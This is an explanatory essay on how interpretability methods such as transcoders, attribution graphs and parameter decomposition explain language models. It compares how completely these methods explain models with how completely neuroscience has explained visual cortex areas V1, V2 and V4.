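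The researchers first train a cross-layer transcoder, a version of the transcoder in which each feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The largest had 10 million features for the 18-layer model and 30 million for Haiku. Cross-layer features make the graphs shorter because a single feature can represent a concept that several layers would otherwise pass along and strengthen. Researchers can also use neurons for this step. Arora, Wu and colleagues found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE features.

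Replacing every MLP layer with the transcoder gives a replacement model that keeps the original attention heads. In the 18-layer model, the best replacement chose the same next token as the original about 50% of the time. This test was harder than average because it included only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence. But the result also shows that small errors in each layer add up, so the replacement often chooses a different token.

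To study one prompt, the researchers correct the replacement model with error terms. If an MLP layer adds 10 in some direction and the transcoder's features supply 8, the error term supplies the missing 2. The researchers also hold the attention patterns and a scaling step called normalisation at their values from the original run. The error terms guarantee that the corrected model gives exactly the same output as the original on this prompt, so the match is not evidence that the explanation is complete.

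The graph consists of the active features, the tokens of the prompt, the error terms and the possible outputs, with connections between them. The strength of a connection from feature s to feature t is

strength = activation of s × weight from s to t

Because attention and normalisation are fixed, these effects add together. If a basketball feature receives 3 from features for Michael Jordan, 1 from features for sport and −0.5 from an error term, its total input is 3.5. Error terms can affect features, but the graph does not explain where the error terms come from.

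Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections, so the researchers prune the graph, keeping the nodes and connections with the most influence on the output. This typically removes nine tenths of the nodes while reducing the share of behaviour explained by about 20%. For a prompt about a made-up acronym, they compared several levels of pruning using a completeness score, which measures how much of the input to the important nodes the graph accounts for:

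| Nodes kept | Completeness score |
|---|---|
| 236 | 0.87 |
| 137 | 0.83 |
| 55 (the default) | 0.70 |
| 27 | 0.58 |

Finally, the researchers group related features by hand and test the resulting explanation by changing features in the original model. In the Michael Jordan graph, the words "plays" and "sport" lead to features that promote sports in general, while features for Michael Jordan and other celebrities lead to basketball. Suppressing either group strongly affected the answer but affected the other group less, as expected if the two paths run in parallel.

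This goes further than the DeepMind team could, but it does not fully answer their question. One early feature already detects "Michael Jordan" as a pair of tokens, and the graph shows what that feature does next but not how the original neurons detect the pair. Some other features in the group are polysemantic, including one that responds more strongly to the word "synergy" than to Michael Jordan.

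### How often the graphs were informative

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applied the method to a range of behaviours in Claude 3.5 Haiku. In one example, the model completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The graph suggested that the model first identifies Texas and then its capital, while also using a more direct shortcut. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California features from another prompt, the model answered "Sacramento", which showed that the intermediate step was real, at least on this prompt.

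The researchers estimated that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They chose their published examples from these successes, and warned that even those examples capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The estimate is rough and depends on their own judgement of what is satisfying, but it is useful because few circuit studies report how often their method failed.

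Ameisen and colleagues also tested whether the graphs predict what happens inside the original model. One feature's influence on another in the graph had a correlation of 0.72 with how much the second feature changed when they ablated the first. This is reasonably good, though predictions were much worse for effects many layers later. Tests like this can reveal where the transcoder works differently from the MLP layers it replaces.

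Labels are another source of error. For two-digit addition, the researchers could check each feature on all 10,000 possible problems, and they found that they had mislabelled many features when judging only by examples of text. For instance, they had taken one feature to mean that the sum ended in 5, but it responded only to a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9. Most concepts have no complete list of cases to check against, so similar mistakes in other labels would be harder to notice.

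Error terms sometimes hide nearly everything of interest. Haiku refused a request for malware that Ameisen and colleagues had written with scrambled spelling, but almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so they could not trace what had triggered the refusal. The transcoder probably worked badly because the text was so unlike its training data, which is a concern for using these graphs to understand jailbreaks.

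The graphs also show only active features, though inactive ones can matter. Haiku has "can't answer" features that lead it to say it can't answer, and features for familiar people suppress them. Explaining why the model invents an answer about someone unfamiliar would require showing why the "can't answer" features stayed off, but a standard graph leaves them out.

### Explaining where attention goes

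The graphs also take the original attention patterns as given, so they show what information a head moved but not why it attended to that position. For a prompt that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later ends with "Aunt", the graph shows only that the model predicted "Sally" because "Sally" appeared earlier. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that work on induction heads had explained more than this in 2021. In a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph shows information flowing from option B to the answer "B", but not how the model identified B as correct.

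Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, addressed this gap four months later. The score that determines how much a head attends from one position to another is a product of the residual streams at the two positions. If each stream is a sum of features, the score becomes a sum over pairs of features:

attention score = sum of fᵢgⱼ(dᵢ · Wdⱼ) + terms for biases and errors

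Here fᵢ and gⱼ are the activations of features at the attending position and the position it attends to, dᵢ and dⱼ are their directions, and W combines the head's query and key matrices. Sorting the terms by size shows which pairs of features most increase the head's attention score.

In the "Aunt Sally" example, the relevant heads attended to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. Earlier heads had used the first "Aunt" to mark "Sally" as an aunt's name. When the researchers suppressed this mark in the relevant heads, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted other common names for aunts. This resembles the two-step induction circuit from the toy models, but the heads match a more abstract property than token identity. In the multiple-choice example, heads attended to tokens where features for a correct answer were active.

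The method explains attention scores better than attention patterns. A head divides its attention among all positions, so it may attend to "Sally" partly because other names scored poorly, and researchers still have to look for such cases by hand. The researchers also used SAEs on the residual stream instead of transcoders, to avoid tracing chains of heads through many layers. This made attention easier to explain but the MLPs somewhat harder, because effects that pass through MLP layers no longer simply add up.

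### Training models to have fewer connections

In 2025, researchers at OpenAI tried to make models easier to explain by training weight-sparse transformers, in which most weights are exactly zero. If 99% of a GPT-2 small neuron's 1,536 weights were zero, only about 15 would remain, few enough for a researcher to examine each one. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), classes weight-sparse training among methods that build interpretability into a model rather than look for it after training.

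The circuits that carry out individual tasks in sparse models are small and comparatively easy to read, but the models are less capable than ordinary ones. This drop in capability can be measured on the same scale as the incompleteness of an explanation. If a sparse model had a loss of 3.3 and an ordinary model trained with the same compute had a loss of 3.0, the sparse model would be as good as an ordinary model trained with 15% of that compute. However, the explanation would describe the sparse model's own weights rather than a separate replacement model that might work differently.

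The approach does not directly explain models that developers have already trained. A circuit in a sparse model suggests what to look for in an ordinary one, but the ordinary model may solve the task in another way. Small networks that learned modular addition equally well used different algorithms. Sheng and Fu's comparison of circuits showed that it can be hard even to tell whether a sparse model and an ordinary one share a circuit.

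### Breaking up the weights of a language model

Parameter decomposition applies to ordinary models and starts from the weights instead of the activations. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) made an earlier and very expensive version of the idea cheaper by writing each weight matrix W as a sum of very simple matrices, called subcomponents:

W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + u₃v₃ᵀ + …

Each subcomponent measures how far its input points in one direction, v, and adds that amount of another direction, u, to the output. Many different sets of subcomponents add up to the same matrix, so training has to select one that reflects how the model works.

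In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) at Goodfire extended the method to a small but complete language model. They require the subcomponents to add up to the original weights, with only a small remainder. For each token, a second network estimates which subcomponents the model needs, and training favours needing as few as possible. Removing any combination of the others, fully or partly, should leave the output almost unchanged. To enforce this, the researchers search during training for the removals that change the output most.

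The last requirement rules out explanations that just memorise the answers. A decomposition could have a separate part for every text in the training data, each producing the right output for that text alone. Running only the "needed" part would then reproduce the model's output perfectly but reveal nothing about how the model works. This decomposition would fail once other parts were switched on too, because the parts would interfere with each other.

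The model has four layers and 67 million parameters. The researchers decomposed all 24 weight matrices in its layers, which hold about 28 million of those parameters, but left out the token embedding. They allowed up to 38,912 subcomponents, and training used only about 10,000. The model needed an average of 205 on each token. Bushnaq and colleagues measured coverage by finding the point in the model's own training at which it had been equally good:

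| Subcomponents switched on | Loss | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents | 2.72 | 82% |
| Needed ones, plus random amounts of the others | 2.84 | 27% |
| Needed ones only | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only those with an estimated importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

The 82% is a check that the decomposition lost little of the weights. It doesn't measure how much researchers understand, because nothing is simplified when everything is switched on. The 12% is closer to what a short explanation of each token preserves. It is similar to the 10% for GPT-4's SAE, but it covers every layer at once, while the SAE replaced only one. The models differ enormously in size and perhaps in how efficiently their developers trained them, so this comparison is weak evidence that one method is better. Such figures also depend heavily on the curve used. The power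 law from the first example would have given about 20% instead of 12%.

When the researchers varied the number of available subcomponents over an eightfold range, the number in use after training stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, by a somewhat different count. With transcoders, the number of features kept growing as the researchers allowed for more, often because old features split. A stable count would give researchers an agreed total for working out what share of a model they have explained. Bushnaq and colleagues report a stable count in every other model they have decomposed with this method or its predecessor, including toy models and an even smaller language model, but nobody has yet shown one in a large model.

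The subcomponents also suggest that attention heads are not always the right unit of analysis. The model has a head that attends mostly to the previous token, but one pair of subcomponents spread across several heads produced much of this behaviour. When the researchers removed the pair's contribution, attention to recent tokens collapsed in every head where it had been moderate or strong. An explanation based only on the best previous-token head would have been incomplete.

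### Six subcomponents or 150?

Bushnaq and colleagues traced several predictions through the model. After "The princess lost", it gives "her" a probability of 0.586. They searched for the fewest subcomponents that could make this prediction and found six, arranged in two paths. One carries information about the subject's female gender from "princess" to "lost", and the other detects the verb and makes a pronoun more likely. With only these six switched on, the probability of "her" rose to 0.895.

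This circuit is excellent by the usual standard because it is small, readable and better at the task than the full model. But when the researchers switched other subcomponents back on in the most damaging combination they could find, the probability of the right answer fell below 0.0005. The six subcomponents could produce the right answer but could not suppress the parts of the model that favour other words. A search that required the prediction to hold under such combinations kept 150 subcomponents, and even then the worst combination lowered the probability to 0.443.

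| Prediction | Smallest set that gives the answer | Set found with damaging combinations |
|---|---|---|
| "her" after "The princess lost" | 6 | 150 |
| "his" after "The prince lost" | 6 | 160 |
| A closing angle bracket | 14 | 158 |

The researchers suspect that many published circuits have the same fault, because most methods test a circuit only with the rest of the model removed. This could help explain how Chen and colleagues found several nearly separate circuits for the indirect-object task. Each circuit might be enough to produce the answer while leaving out most of what the full model does to reach it.

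Bushnaq and colleagues did not try to explain all 150 subcomponents. Their graphs, like Anthropic's, show how strongly one part affects another on a prompt, but not the rule by which the parts combine in the model's neurons. Nobody could compute the model's output from such a graph alone, and the graph falls even further short of ARC's standard.

The decomposition did let the researchers make a simple edit. They changed what one subcomponent adds to the residual stream, so that the model tended to complete text emoticons with a surprised face. An ordinary fine-tuning method did better with 947 examples. With only 10, fine-tuning did less damage than the edit near the emoticons but more elsewhere. The result shows that such edits are possible, but most behaviours may be harder to change, because the researchers deliberately picked one that depended on a few specialised subcomponents.

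### One prompt, one task, one layer or every weight

These explanations differ in what they cover, so researchers can't rank them on a single scale:

| Approach | What one result covers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| SAE | One layer, on many kinds of text | How the model computes and uses the features |
| Attribution graph | One prompt | Attention choices, inactive features and the source of errors |
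| Indirect-object circuit | One task | Other tasks, and the work of the MLP layers |
| Weight-sparse transformer | One task per circuit, in a specially trained model | Ordinary models |
| Parameter decomposition | Every weight matrix in the layers of a small model | The embedding, and how the parts combine |

The indirect-object circuit kept 87% of the model's preference for the right name, GPT-4 with the SAE performed at the level of a model with 10% of its compute, and attribution graphs were informative for about a quarter of prompts. Each of these percentages is a share of a different total. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (Yin, Wei and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that produces one circuit for a whole task, and describes such circuits as complementary to graphs of single prompts. A task circuit can miss what is special about one prompt, while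 a graph of one prompt can't show which steps the model would repeat on other prompts.

To explain a whole model, researchers would have to combine explanations of its behaviour on many prompts. The graphs for "princess" and "prince" share 95 subcomponents at the same positions, so together they contain 215 instead of 310. If such overlaps are common, an account of the model would grow more slowly than the number of prompts. But combining explanations works only if the parts needed for one prompt do not disturb the model's behaviour on another.

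Bushnaq and colleagues designed their method to ensure this, but have only partly succeeded. They searched for harmful combinations of supposedly unneeded subcomponents and measured how far the model's predictions moved, using a score that is zero when nothing changes. The score was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching and 40.2 after 320. Some of these combinations may be too unusual to ever arise when researchers combine real explanations. Nobody yet knows how well a decomposition must withstand such combinations for explanations of single prompts to add up to an explanation of the model.

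## How much of V1 did its early successes explain?

By 2005, neuroscientists had studied V1 for more than 40 years, and their standard model of how its neurons respond to images had passed many tests. But that year Bruno Olshausen and David Field estimated that about 85% of V1's function was still unexplained. Much of their argument concerned which neurons and images researchers had chosen to study. The streetlight criticism of interpretability is also based on how researchers choose what to study.

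### Simple and complex cells

In the late 1950s, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel recorded from single V1 neurons in anaesthetised cats while showing the animals spots and bars of light. Signals from the eyes reach V1 through a relay called the lateral geniculate nucleus (LGN). Neurons in the retina and the LGN mostly respond to a small spot that is brighter or darker than its surroundings. Many V1 neurons responded instead to a bar or an edge at a particular angle.

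A neuron's receptive field is the part of the visual field where light affects the neuron. Hubel and Wiesel called a neuron simple if its receptive field met four conditions, quoted in *Do We Know What the Early Visual System Does?* (Carandini, Demb and colleagues, 2005). The field had to have separate regions where light raised or lowered the firing rate. The effects of light had to add up within a region, and they had to cancel out between opposing regions. The neuron's responses to still or moving spots of other shapes had to be predictable from a map of the regions.

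Neurons that failed any of these conditions were complex cells. A typical complex cell also prefers bars at one angle, but it responds to light and dark bars alike, anywhere in its receptive field. Researchers who use these definitions generally find the two types in about equal numbers.

### The standard model

The standard model expresses this description as a calculation in three steps. It starts with a linear filter:

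L = sum of K(x, y, t) × I(x, y, t)

Here I is the brightness of each point of the image over the last fraction of a second. K is the neuron's filter, which is positive where light raises the firing rate and negative where light lowers it. Suppose a filter has three vertical strips with weights −1, 2 and −1. A bright vertical bar on the middle strip gives L = 2, while one on the left strip gives −1. A horizontal bar covers all three strips equally and gives zero, so the neuron responds more to a vertical bar on the middle strip than to a horizontal bar.

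The second step is a nonlinearity. A neuron cannot fire fewer than zero spikes, so the model sets negative values of L to zero and squares the rest. The third step, normalisation, divides the result by the activity of all the neurons that cover the same part of the visual field:

R = max(L, 0)² / (σ² + sum of max(Lⱼ, 0)²)

R is the response as a fraction of its maximum, σ is a constant, and the sum includes the neuron itself. If σ is 1, L is 3 and no other neuron is active, the response is 9/10, or 0.9. Doubling the image's contrast doubles L but raises the response only to 36/37, or 0.97. If a second pattern is added at the original contrast, leaving this neuron's L unchanged but giving another neuron an L of 3, the response falls to 9/19, or 0.47. Researchers had seen both effects in real neurons, whose responses level off at high contrast and fall when a pattern that evokes no response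 by itself is added to their preferred pattern.

Complex cells need at least two filters. In the usual version, called the energy model, both filters prefer the same angle and the same width of stripe, but one is shifted by a quarter of a cycle:

R = L₁² + L₂²

When a grating (a pattern of regular stripes) moves across the receptive field, the two outputs vary as A cos φ and A sin φ. Their squares add up to A², so the response does not depend on where the stripes are. Swapping light and dark reverses the sign of both outputs but leaves their squares unchanged.

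### What the model got right

This was a success because researchers could measure a neuron's filter with simple patterns and then predict its responses to other patterns. According to Carandini and colleagues, a simple cell's filter accurately predicts which angle, stripe width and speed of grating the neuron prefers. It predicts responses to other gratings less accurately, and a purely linear filter makes the neuron look less selective than it is. Adding a threshold corrects much of this error.

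Experiments that did not assume the energy model also support it. Researchers showed cats tens of thousands of images, collected the ones that came just before a spike, and calculated which patterns had affected the neuron. For most complex cells, they found two filters about a quarter of a cycle apart, which they used to predict the neuron's preferred angle to within 3.6 degrees on average. The agreement is less striking than it seems because the method is particularly good at finding squared filters. Some complex cells in monkeys also had additional filters, including suppressive ones.

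### The five problems

Olshausen and Field questioned whether these results applied to most of V1 under natural conditions, though they did not dispute the results themselves. They grouped their reasons for doubt into five problems.

They called one problem biased sampling. Researchers traditionally lowered an electrode into the cortex until it picked up an active neuron, so they missed quiet ones. Estimates of the brain's energy use suggest that neurons in primate cortex fire less than about once per second on average, but many studies reported resting rates well above that. Olshausen's *What is the other 85% of V1 doing?* illustrated the problem with an exponential distribution of firing rates. If the true average is one spike per second and researchers notice only neurons that fire faster than that, they miss 63% of the population, and the neurons they find average two spikes per second.

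Biased stimuli were another concern. Even a patch of 8 by 8 pixels with 64 shades of grey has more than 10¹⁰⁰ possible versions, so nobody can test them all. Researchers mostly used bars, spots and gratings. If a neuron is linear, its responses to a well-chosen small set of stimuli determine its responses to all others. But V1 neurons are nonlinear, so their responses to bars, spots and gratings may not predict their responses to other images.

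Olshausen and Field called theories biased because researchers were encouraged to present tidy stories and to show where a theory worked rather than where it failed. Their main example was the division into simple and complex cells. Several studies had found a continuous range between the two, and suggested that the apparent division might come from the way researchers measured the neurons. David Tolhurst, who was more favourable to the standard model, also saw a problem with the division in his part of the 2005 review. Under the original definition, researchers must reclassify a simple cell as complex if a map fails to predict its responses, so the theory of simple cells, taken literally, could never fail.

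The problem of interdependence and context arises because V1 neurons get most of their input from other neurons in the cortex. Even in layer 4, where most signals from the LGN arrive, the LGN supplies less than 5% of the excitatory input. In one experiment on 122 neurons, a background of small lines around the receptive field reduced responses by 34% on average. Recording from one neuron at a time reveals little about such interactions. According to Olshausen's *Things we know, and don't know, about biological vision*, a square millimetre of cortex contains about 100,000 neurons, which process signals from only about 14 by 14 sampling points on the retina.

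Olshausen and Field used the term "ecological deviance" for the difference between the model's predictions and neurons' responses to natural scenes. Olshausen and three colleagues showed anaesthetised cats film clips, including scenes from *The Big Lebowski*. They measured each neuron's filter with an artificial pattern, fitted a nonlinearity, and compared the model's predictions with the neuron's responses to the film. For nearly all the neurons, the correlation was well below 0.5, so the model explained less than a quarter of the variance.

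That test left out normalisation, so it did not test the full standard model. But Olshausen argued that adding such terms would probably not be enough, because models of V1 often missed a burst of firing completely or predicted one that did not happen. Normalisation can make a response larger or smaller, but if the filter's output is zero, the formula predicts no response whatever the other neurons do. In the LGN, by contrast, a linear model predicted nearly every burst, and its errors were mostly in the size of the bursts.

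### The 85% estimate

The estimate multiplies the share of neurons that researchers had studied by the share of those neurons' responses that they could explain. Olshausen thought researchers had missed 5–10% of V1 neurons because their electrical signals were too small, another 5–10% because they did not seem to respond to images, and 50–60% because they rarely fired. These add up to 60–80%. Allowing for some overlap, he estimated that researchers had adequately sampled 40% of V1 neurons, a figure he called generous.

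For those neurons, the models of the time explained 30–40% of the variance in responses to natural scenes, which gives

0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12

0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16

The explained share is therefore 12–16%, leaving 84–88% unexplained, or about 85%.

This rough calculation counts every missed neuron as completely unexplained. If the models worked equally well on those neurons, the unexplained share would be 60–70%. The calculation also treats variance as a measure of function, but a neuron's response to the same image varies between showings, and no model based on the image alone can predict this variation. A fairer score uses only the explainable variance, the part that repeats. If half of the variance were random, a model that explained 20% of all the variance would have explained 40% of what it could. The exact figure of 85% is therefore not very meaningful, but even if the models worked equally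 well on the missed neurons, they left more than half of the variance unexplained.

### More favourable assessments

The 2005 review included both Olshausen's criticism and contributions from researchers who had more confidence in the standard model. Their results varied greatly with the neurons and images they used:

| Neurons | What the model had to predict | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A retinal neuron in a guinea pig | Responses to a flickering spot | 81% of variance |
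| The best-predicted V1 simple cell in a ferret study | Responses to 500 photographs | Correlation of 0.73, or 53% of variance |
| V1 complex cells in cats | Responses to natural images | Far below the possible maximum for most cells |
| V1 neurons in monkeys | Responses to films imitating natural vision | About 40% of explainable variance |

Tolhurst argued that the linear filter captured the gist of how simple cells responded to photographs. The most effective photograph for the ferret neuron contained the kind of border its map predicted, though with light and dark reversed, and the neuron fired when the picture disappeared. He saw little evidence that nonlinear effects changed the basic features that activate a simple cell. This is a reasonable defence of the model as a description of what simple cells prefer, but a weaker reply to the whole criticism, because the neuron was the best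 in its study and the photographs were still and lasted a tenth of a second.

Jack Gallant, who contributed the 40% figure, thought that a better account of how responses change over time would raise it substantially. Carandini and colleagues noted that nobody appeared to have built a V1 model with many of the known nonlinear effects and tested it on complex films. The low scores might therefore have meant that the standard approach was wrong, or only that the model was unfinished.

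### Recording from a broader sample

Later studies reduced the sampling problem by recording from many neurons at once. In *Testing our conceptual understanding of V1 function*, Köster and Olshausen (2013) inserted probes with 32 recording sites through all the layers of cat V1. They analysed 103 neurons, without searching for ones that responded well to gratings. The cats watched natural films, and the researchers tried to predict in which 20-millisecond intervals each neuron would fire.

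For most of the neurons, the predictions were only slightly better than chance. Using a threshold they called arbitrary, the researchers counted 62% of the neurons in layer 4 as visually responsive, but only 8% in layer 6, the deepest. The models also worked best in layer 4 and the layers above it, which suggests that earlier studies had drawn disproportionately on layers that are easier to model. A more flexible nonlinear model did better than a linear filter on 94 of the 103 neurons, though it usually still didn't predict them well.

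Part of the poor performance came from the experiment. The anaesthetised cats' visual responses strengthened and weakened over minutes, which would make any fixed model look worse. Köster and Olshausen included only neurons that fired more than once per second during the long films, so their sample, though broader than earlier ones, still left out the quiet neurons that account for most of the 85% estimate.

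The Allen Institute in Seattle ran a much larger survey in mice. *Sharing neurophysiology data from the Allen Brain Observatory* explains that much of the earlier work used stimuli adjusted by hand to suit each neuron, typically in one visual area at a time. The Allen researchers instead showed every animal the same set of images and films. Their main analysis, which Saskia de Vries and colleagues published in 2020, covered nearly 60,000 neurons in six visual areas of 243 mice.

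The classical account assumes that a neuron's responses to gratings reveal most of what matters about it and that deviations are fairly minor (de Vries, 2020, *A Large-scale Standardized Physiological Pipeline Reveals Functional Organization of the Mouse Visual Cortex*). In the survey, most classes of neurons responded only to particular types of stimuli, so a neuron might respond to natural films but not to gratings. The largest class did not respond reliably to any of the stimuli. The title of Technology Networks' *Nine out of ten visual neurons don't work the way we thought* implies that only about a tenth of the neurons fitted the classical account.

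That tenth covers all six areas, not just V1. The class with no reliable responses was larger in the areas after V1, so the classical account probably does somewhat better in V1 itself. The researchers also measured activity indirectly, using a fluorescent protein that tracks calcium inside the neurons and can miss isolated spikes, so some apparently unresponsive neurons may have responded weakly. Even so, the survey supports Olshausen and Field's suspicion that researchers had got an unrepresentative picture by looking for neurons that respond to gratings.

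### Deep networks as models of V1

Other researchers tried to explain more of the variance in the neurons they could record. *Deep convolutional models improve predictions of macaque V1 responses to natural images* (Cadena, Denfield and colleagues, 2019) compared four models on 166 V1 neurons in two awake macaques. The monkeys saw 1,450 photographs and several textured versions of each, with each image shown for 60 milliseconds.

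The best model used VGG-19, an image network trained to name the main object in a photograph. The researchers ran each picture through the network, took the activations from its fifth layer, and fitted a weighted sum of them to each neuron, followed by a simple nonlinearity. They trained another network directly on the recordings. They compared both with a single linear filter and with a bank of oriented filters that could represent simple cells, complex cells and mixtures of the two:

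| Model | Explainable variance explained |
|---|---|
| Single linear filter with a nonlinearity | 16.3% |
| Bank of oriented filters | 45.6% |
| Network trained on the recordings | 49.8% |
| Features from VGG-19 | 51.6% |

Deep networks beat the best filter model by only six percentage points. Most of the improvement over a single filter came from the filter bank, based on the classical ideas about simple and complex cells. So those ideas were still useful for natural images, although they left more than half of the explainable variance unexplained. The bank did not include normalisation, and Cadena and colleagues knew of no study that had learned the full normalisation step from V1 responses to natural images. Some of the networks' advantage might come from that missing step. The advantage was about the same for simple and complex cells, so the missing computation may be common to most V1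 neurons.

Natural scenes may be less essential for building a model than Olshausen and Field argued in 2005, at least for brief, still pictures. Models trained only on the crudest textures, which looked more like noise than photographs, predicted responses to natural images about as well as models trained on natural images did. But the textures were much more varied than gratings, so this result does not show that gratings would have been enough.

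The study did less to reduce sampling bias. Cadena and colleagues isolated 262 neurons and excluded the 96 whose responses depended too little on the image. The 262 fired 21 times per second on average while the monkeys viewed the pictures, so they were hardly typical of V1, where most neurons rarely fire. Updating the 2005 calculation to 51.6% for the variance explained, while keeping 40% for the neurons sampled, would raise the explained share to only 21%. The 40% is out of date because modern probes sample neurons more evenly, but better predictions for the same neurons still cannot make up for the ones nobody has studied.

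Researchers can now record from many more neurons in mice, and by 2025 they had trained a large network on the activity of tens of thousands of neurons in mice watching films. With little additional data, the network could predict the responses of neurons in new mice, including responses to artificial patterns absent from its training films. Predicting responses to these patterns is better evidence than a high score on more films like those it was trained on. *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex* (Bae, Baptiste and colleagues, 2025) also combined recordings from one mouse with a map of the connections between its neurons. Researchers can use such data to study how V1 neurons affect one another, which was nearly impossible when they recorded neurons one at a time.

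Success in mice may not carry over to macaques, or the reverse. Mice see much less detail. Michael Buice, one of the Allen researchers, acknowledged that mouse vision might work quite differently from human vision, but he thought the cortex might use the same general method of computation in both species. The figures from the two animals are also not comparable, because the Allen survey's figure of one tenth is a share of neurons, while the 51.6% is a share of the variance in the responses of neurons that had already passed a reliability test.

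### Prediction and explanation

Models could now account for about half of the explainable variance in selected neurons, which partly answered the complaint about natural scenes. The results were also a step towards the kind of theory Olshausen and Field had wanted, one that starts from the problems vision has to solve. VGG-19 was trained to recognise objects without brain data, yet its features predicted the responses of V1 neurons better than filters that researchers had designed for the purpose. This suggests that V1's features are useful for recognising objects, although V1 presumably serves many other purposes.

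A model can predict V1 responses well without giving a short account of what the neurons compute. Carandini and colleagues had said that the ultimate test was to predict responses to arbitrary images, but they also wanted models to describe the computation compactly. Cadena and colleagues concede that their best models "lack a concise intuitive description". The standard model can be written in a few lines, and a researcher can see from the formula why a neuron prefers vertical bars. The VGG-19 model has more than 25,000 adjustable weights for each V1 neuron, besides the network's own. To explain V1 with it, researchers would also have to explain VGG-19, which is the same kind of network the Circuits researchers were trying to understand.

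## Did the approach that worked in V1 work in later visual areas?

In V1, Hubel and Wiesel looked for a stimulus property that drives a single neuron, such as the angle of a bar, and described the neuron by that property. Researchers then tried this in later visual areas. In macaques, the main pathway for recognising objects runs from V1 through V2 and V4 to the inferotemporal cortex (IT), where some neurons respond selectively to whole categories such as faces.

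The approach gets harder along this pathway because of a circular problem described in *Higher visual areas act like domain-general filters with strong selectivity*. Researchers have to show an area's neurons the right stimulus to learn what the area encodes, but they don't know which stimulus is right until they know what it encodes. Bars and edges are simple enough to find by trial and error, but a neuron that responds only to a particular combination of shape, colour and texture could stay silent through years of experiments with bars and edges.

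### V2 and natural textures

For a long time, researchers who tested V1 and V2 neurons with gratings, angles and curves found largely similar responses in the two areas. A few properties were more common in V2, such as sensitivity to which side of an edge belongs to an object, but no simple property reliably separated the two areas.

In 2013, a team at New York University found a clearer difference using textures. They measured how a bank of filters, modelled on V1's simple and complex cells, responded to 15 texture photographs. They then made two kinds of artificial image from each photograph. The "noise" images had the same average filter outputs as the photograph, so they contained the right amount of each orientation and stripe width, but they looked like shapeless clouds. The "naturalistic" images also had the same correlations between the outputs of filters at different positions, orientations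 and scales. In a photograph of a brick wall, for example, a strong horizontal edge at one point usually continues a little further along, and only the naturalistic images preserved such regularities.

The team recorded from 102 V1 neurons and 103 V2 neurons in anaesthetised macaques and scored each neuron's preference:

modulation = (response to textures − response to noise) / (response to textures + response to noise)

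A score of 0.33 means that the neuron responded twice as strongly to the naturalistic textures as to the noise. The average in V1 was close to zero. In V2, 63% of the neurons responded significantly more strongly to the textures, compared with 15% in V1. The effect in V2 began soon after the neurons started to respond, while the small effect in V1 came later and may have been feedback from V2. Brain scans of three people showed a similar difference between the areas. The textures with the largest effect on V2 neurons also tended to be the easiest for people to tell apart from noise (a correlation of 0.62, compared with an insignificant 0.21 for V1).

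This success depended on V1 research, because the team needed a model of V1's filters to make the images. But the finding is about the average V2 neuron. More than a third of the neurons had no clear preference, and the score does not predict how a particular neuron will respond to a new photograph.

The effect also depends on context, one of the five problems that Olshausen and Field had raised about V1. In *Contextual modulation of sensitivity to naturalistic image structure in macaque V2*, Ziemba, Freeman and colleagues (2018) found that most V2 neurons had only a modest preference for textures in small patches, and that this preference grew with patch size. The mechanism therefore seems to draw on a larger region than the neuron's receptive field as usually measured. It may still be fairly simple, because *Primate V2 Receptive Fields Derived from Anatomically Identified Large-Scale V1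 Inputs* reproduced the preference in model V2 cells that only summed weighted inputs from V1.

### V4 and the curvature of outlines

The best-known description of V4 neurons is closer in style to the early work on V1. Pasupathy and Connor (2001), in *Shape Representation in Area V4*, combined sharp corners, curves and indentations into 366 closed shapes, including crescents, teardrops and stars, and recorded how V4 neurons in two macaques responded to them. No neuron responded to only one type of shape, but the shapes that most strongly activated a neuron usually shared a feature at one position. For example, one neuron responded to very different shapes if they had a sharp corner at the bottom left.

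The researchers described each part of a shape's outline by two numbers, its angular position around the shape's centre (a) and its curvature (c), which runs from −1 for a sharp indentation to 1 for a sharp corner. The neuron's predicted response to one part of the outline, as a fraction of its maximum, was approximately

e^(−(a − 230)² / (2 × 27²)) × e^(−(c − 1)² / (2 × 0.42²))

The predicted response to a whole shape is the highest value for any of its parts. A sharp corner at the bottom left (225 degrees) gives 98% of the maximum. The same corner directly to the left (180 degrees) gives 18%, and a shallow indentation at the bottom left gives less than 1%.

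For this neuron, the formula's predictions had a correlation of 0.70 with the real responses, or 0.82 when the formula also included the curvature of the neighbouring parts. Predictions based on the orientation of edges, the property that had worked in V1, had a correlation of only 0.25. But this neuron was one of the best. Across neurons, the median correlation with the longer formula was 0.57. It fell to 0.48 on shapes that the researchers had not used to fit the formula, which means the formula explained about 23% of the variance. Some of the remaining variance was random, because the researchers tested most neurons with each shape only five times.

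Pasupathy and Connor also selected which neurons to study. They isolated 409 and chose 222 that responded to curves, angles or similar shapes in preliminary tests, often passing over those that seemed sensitive only to the orientation of bars. They reported on the 109 for which they had completed enough repetitions. This selection was reasonable given their stated aim of studying complex shape, but the results don't show how much of V4 the description covers.

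Later imaging supports the idea that curvature matters in V4. *Curvature-processing domains in primate V4* found clusters of curve-preferring neurons in V4 but not in V1 or V2, although researchers have reported individual neurons with this preference in all three areas.

### Images made for particular neurons

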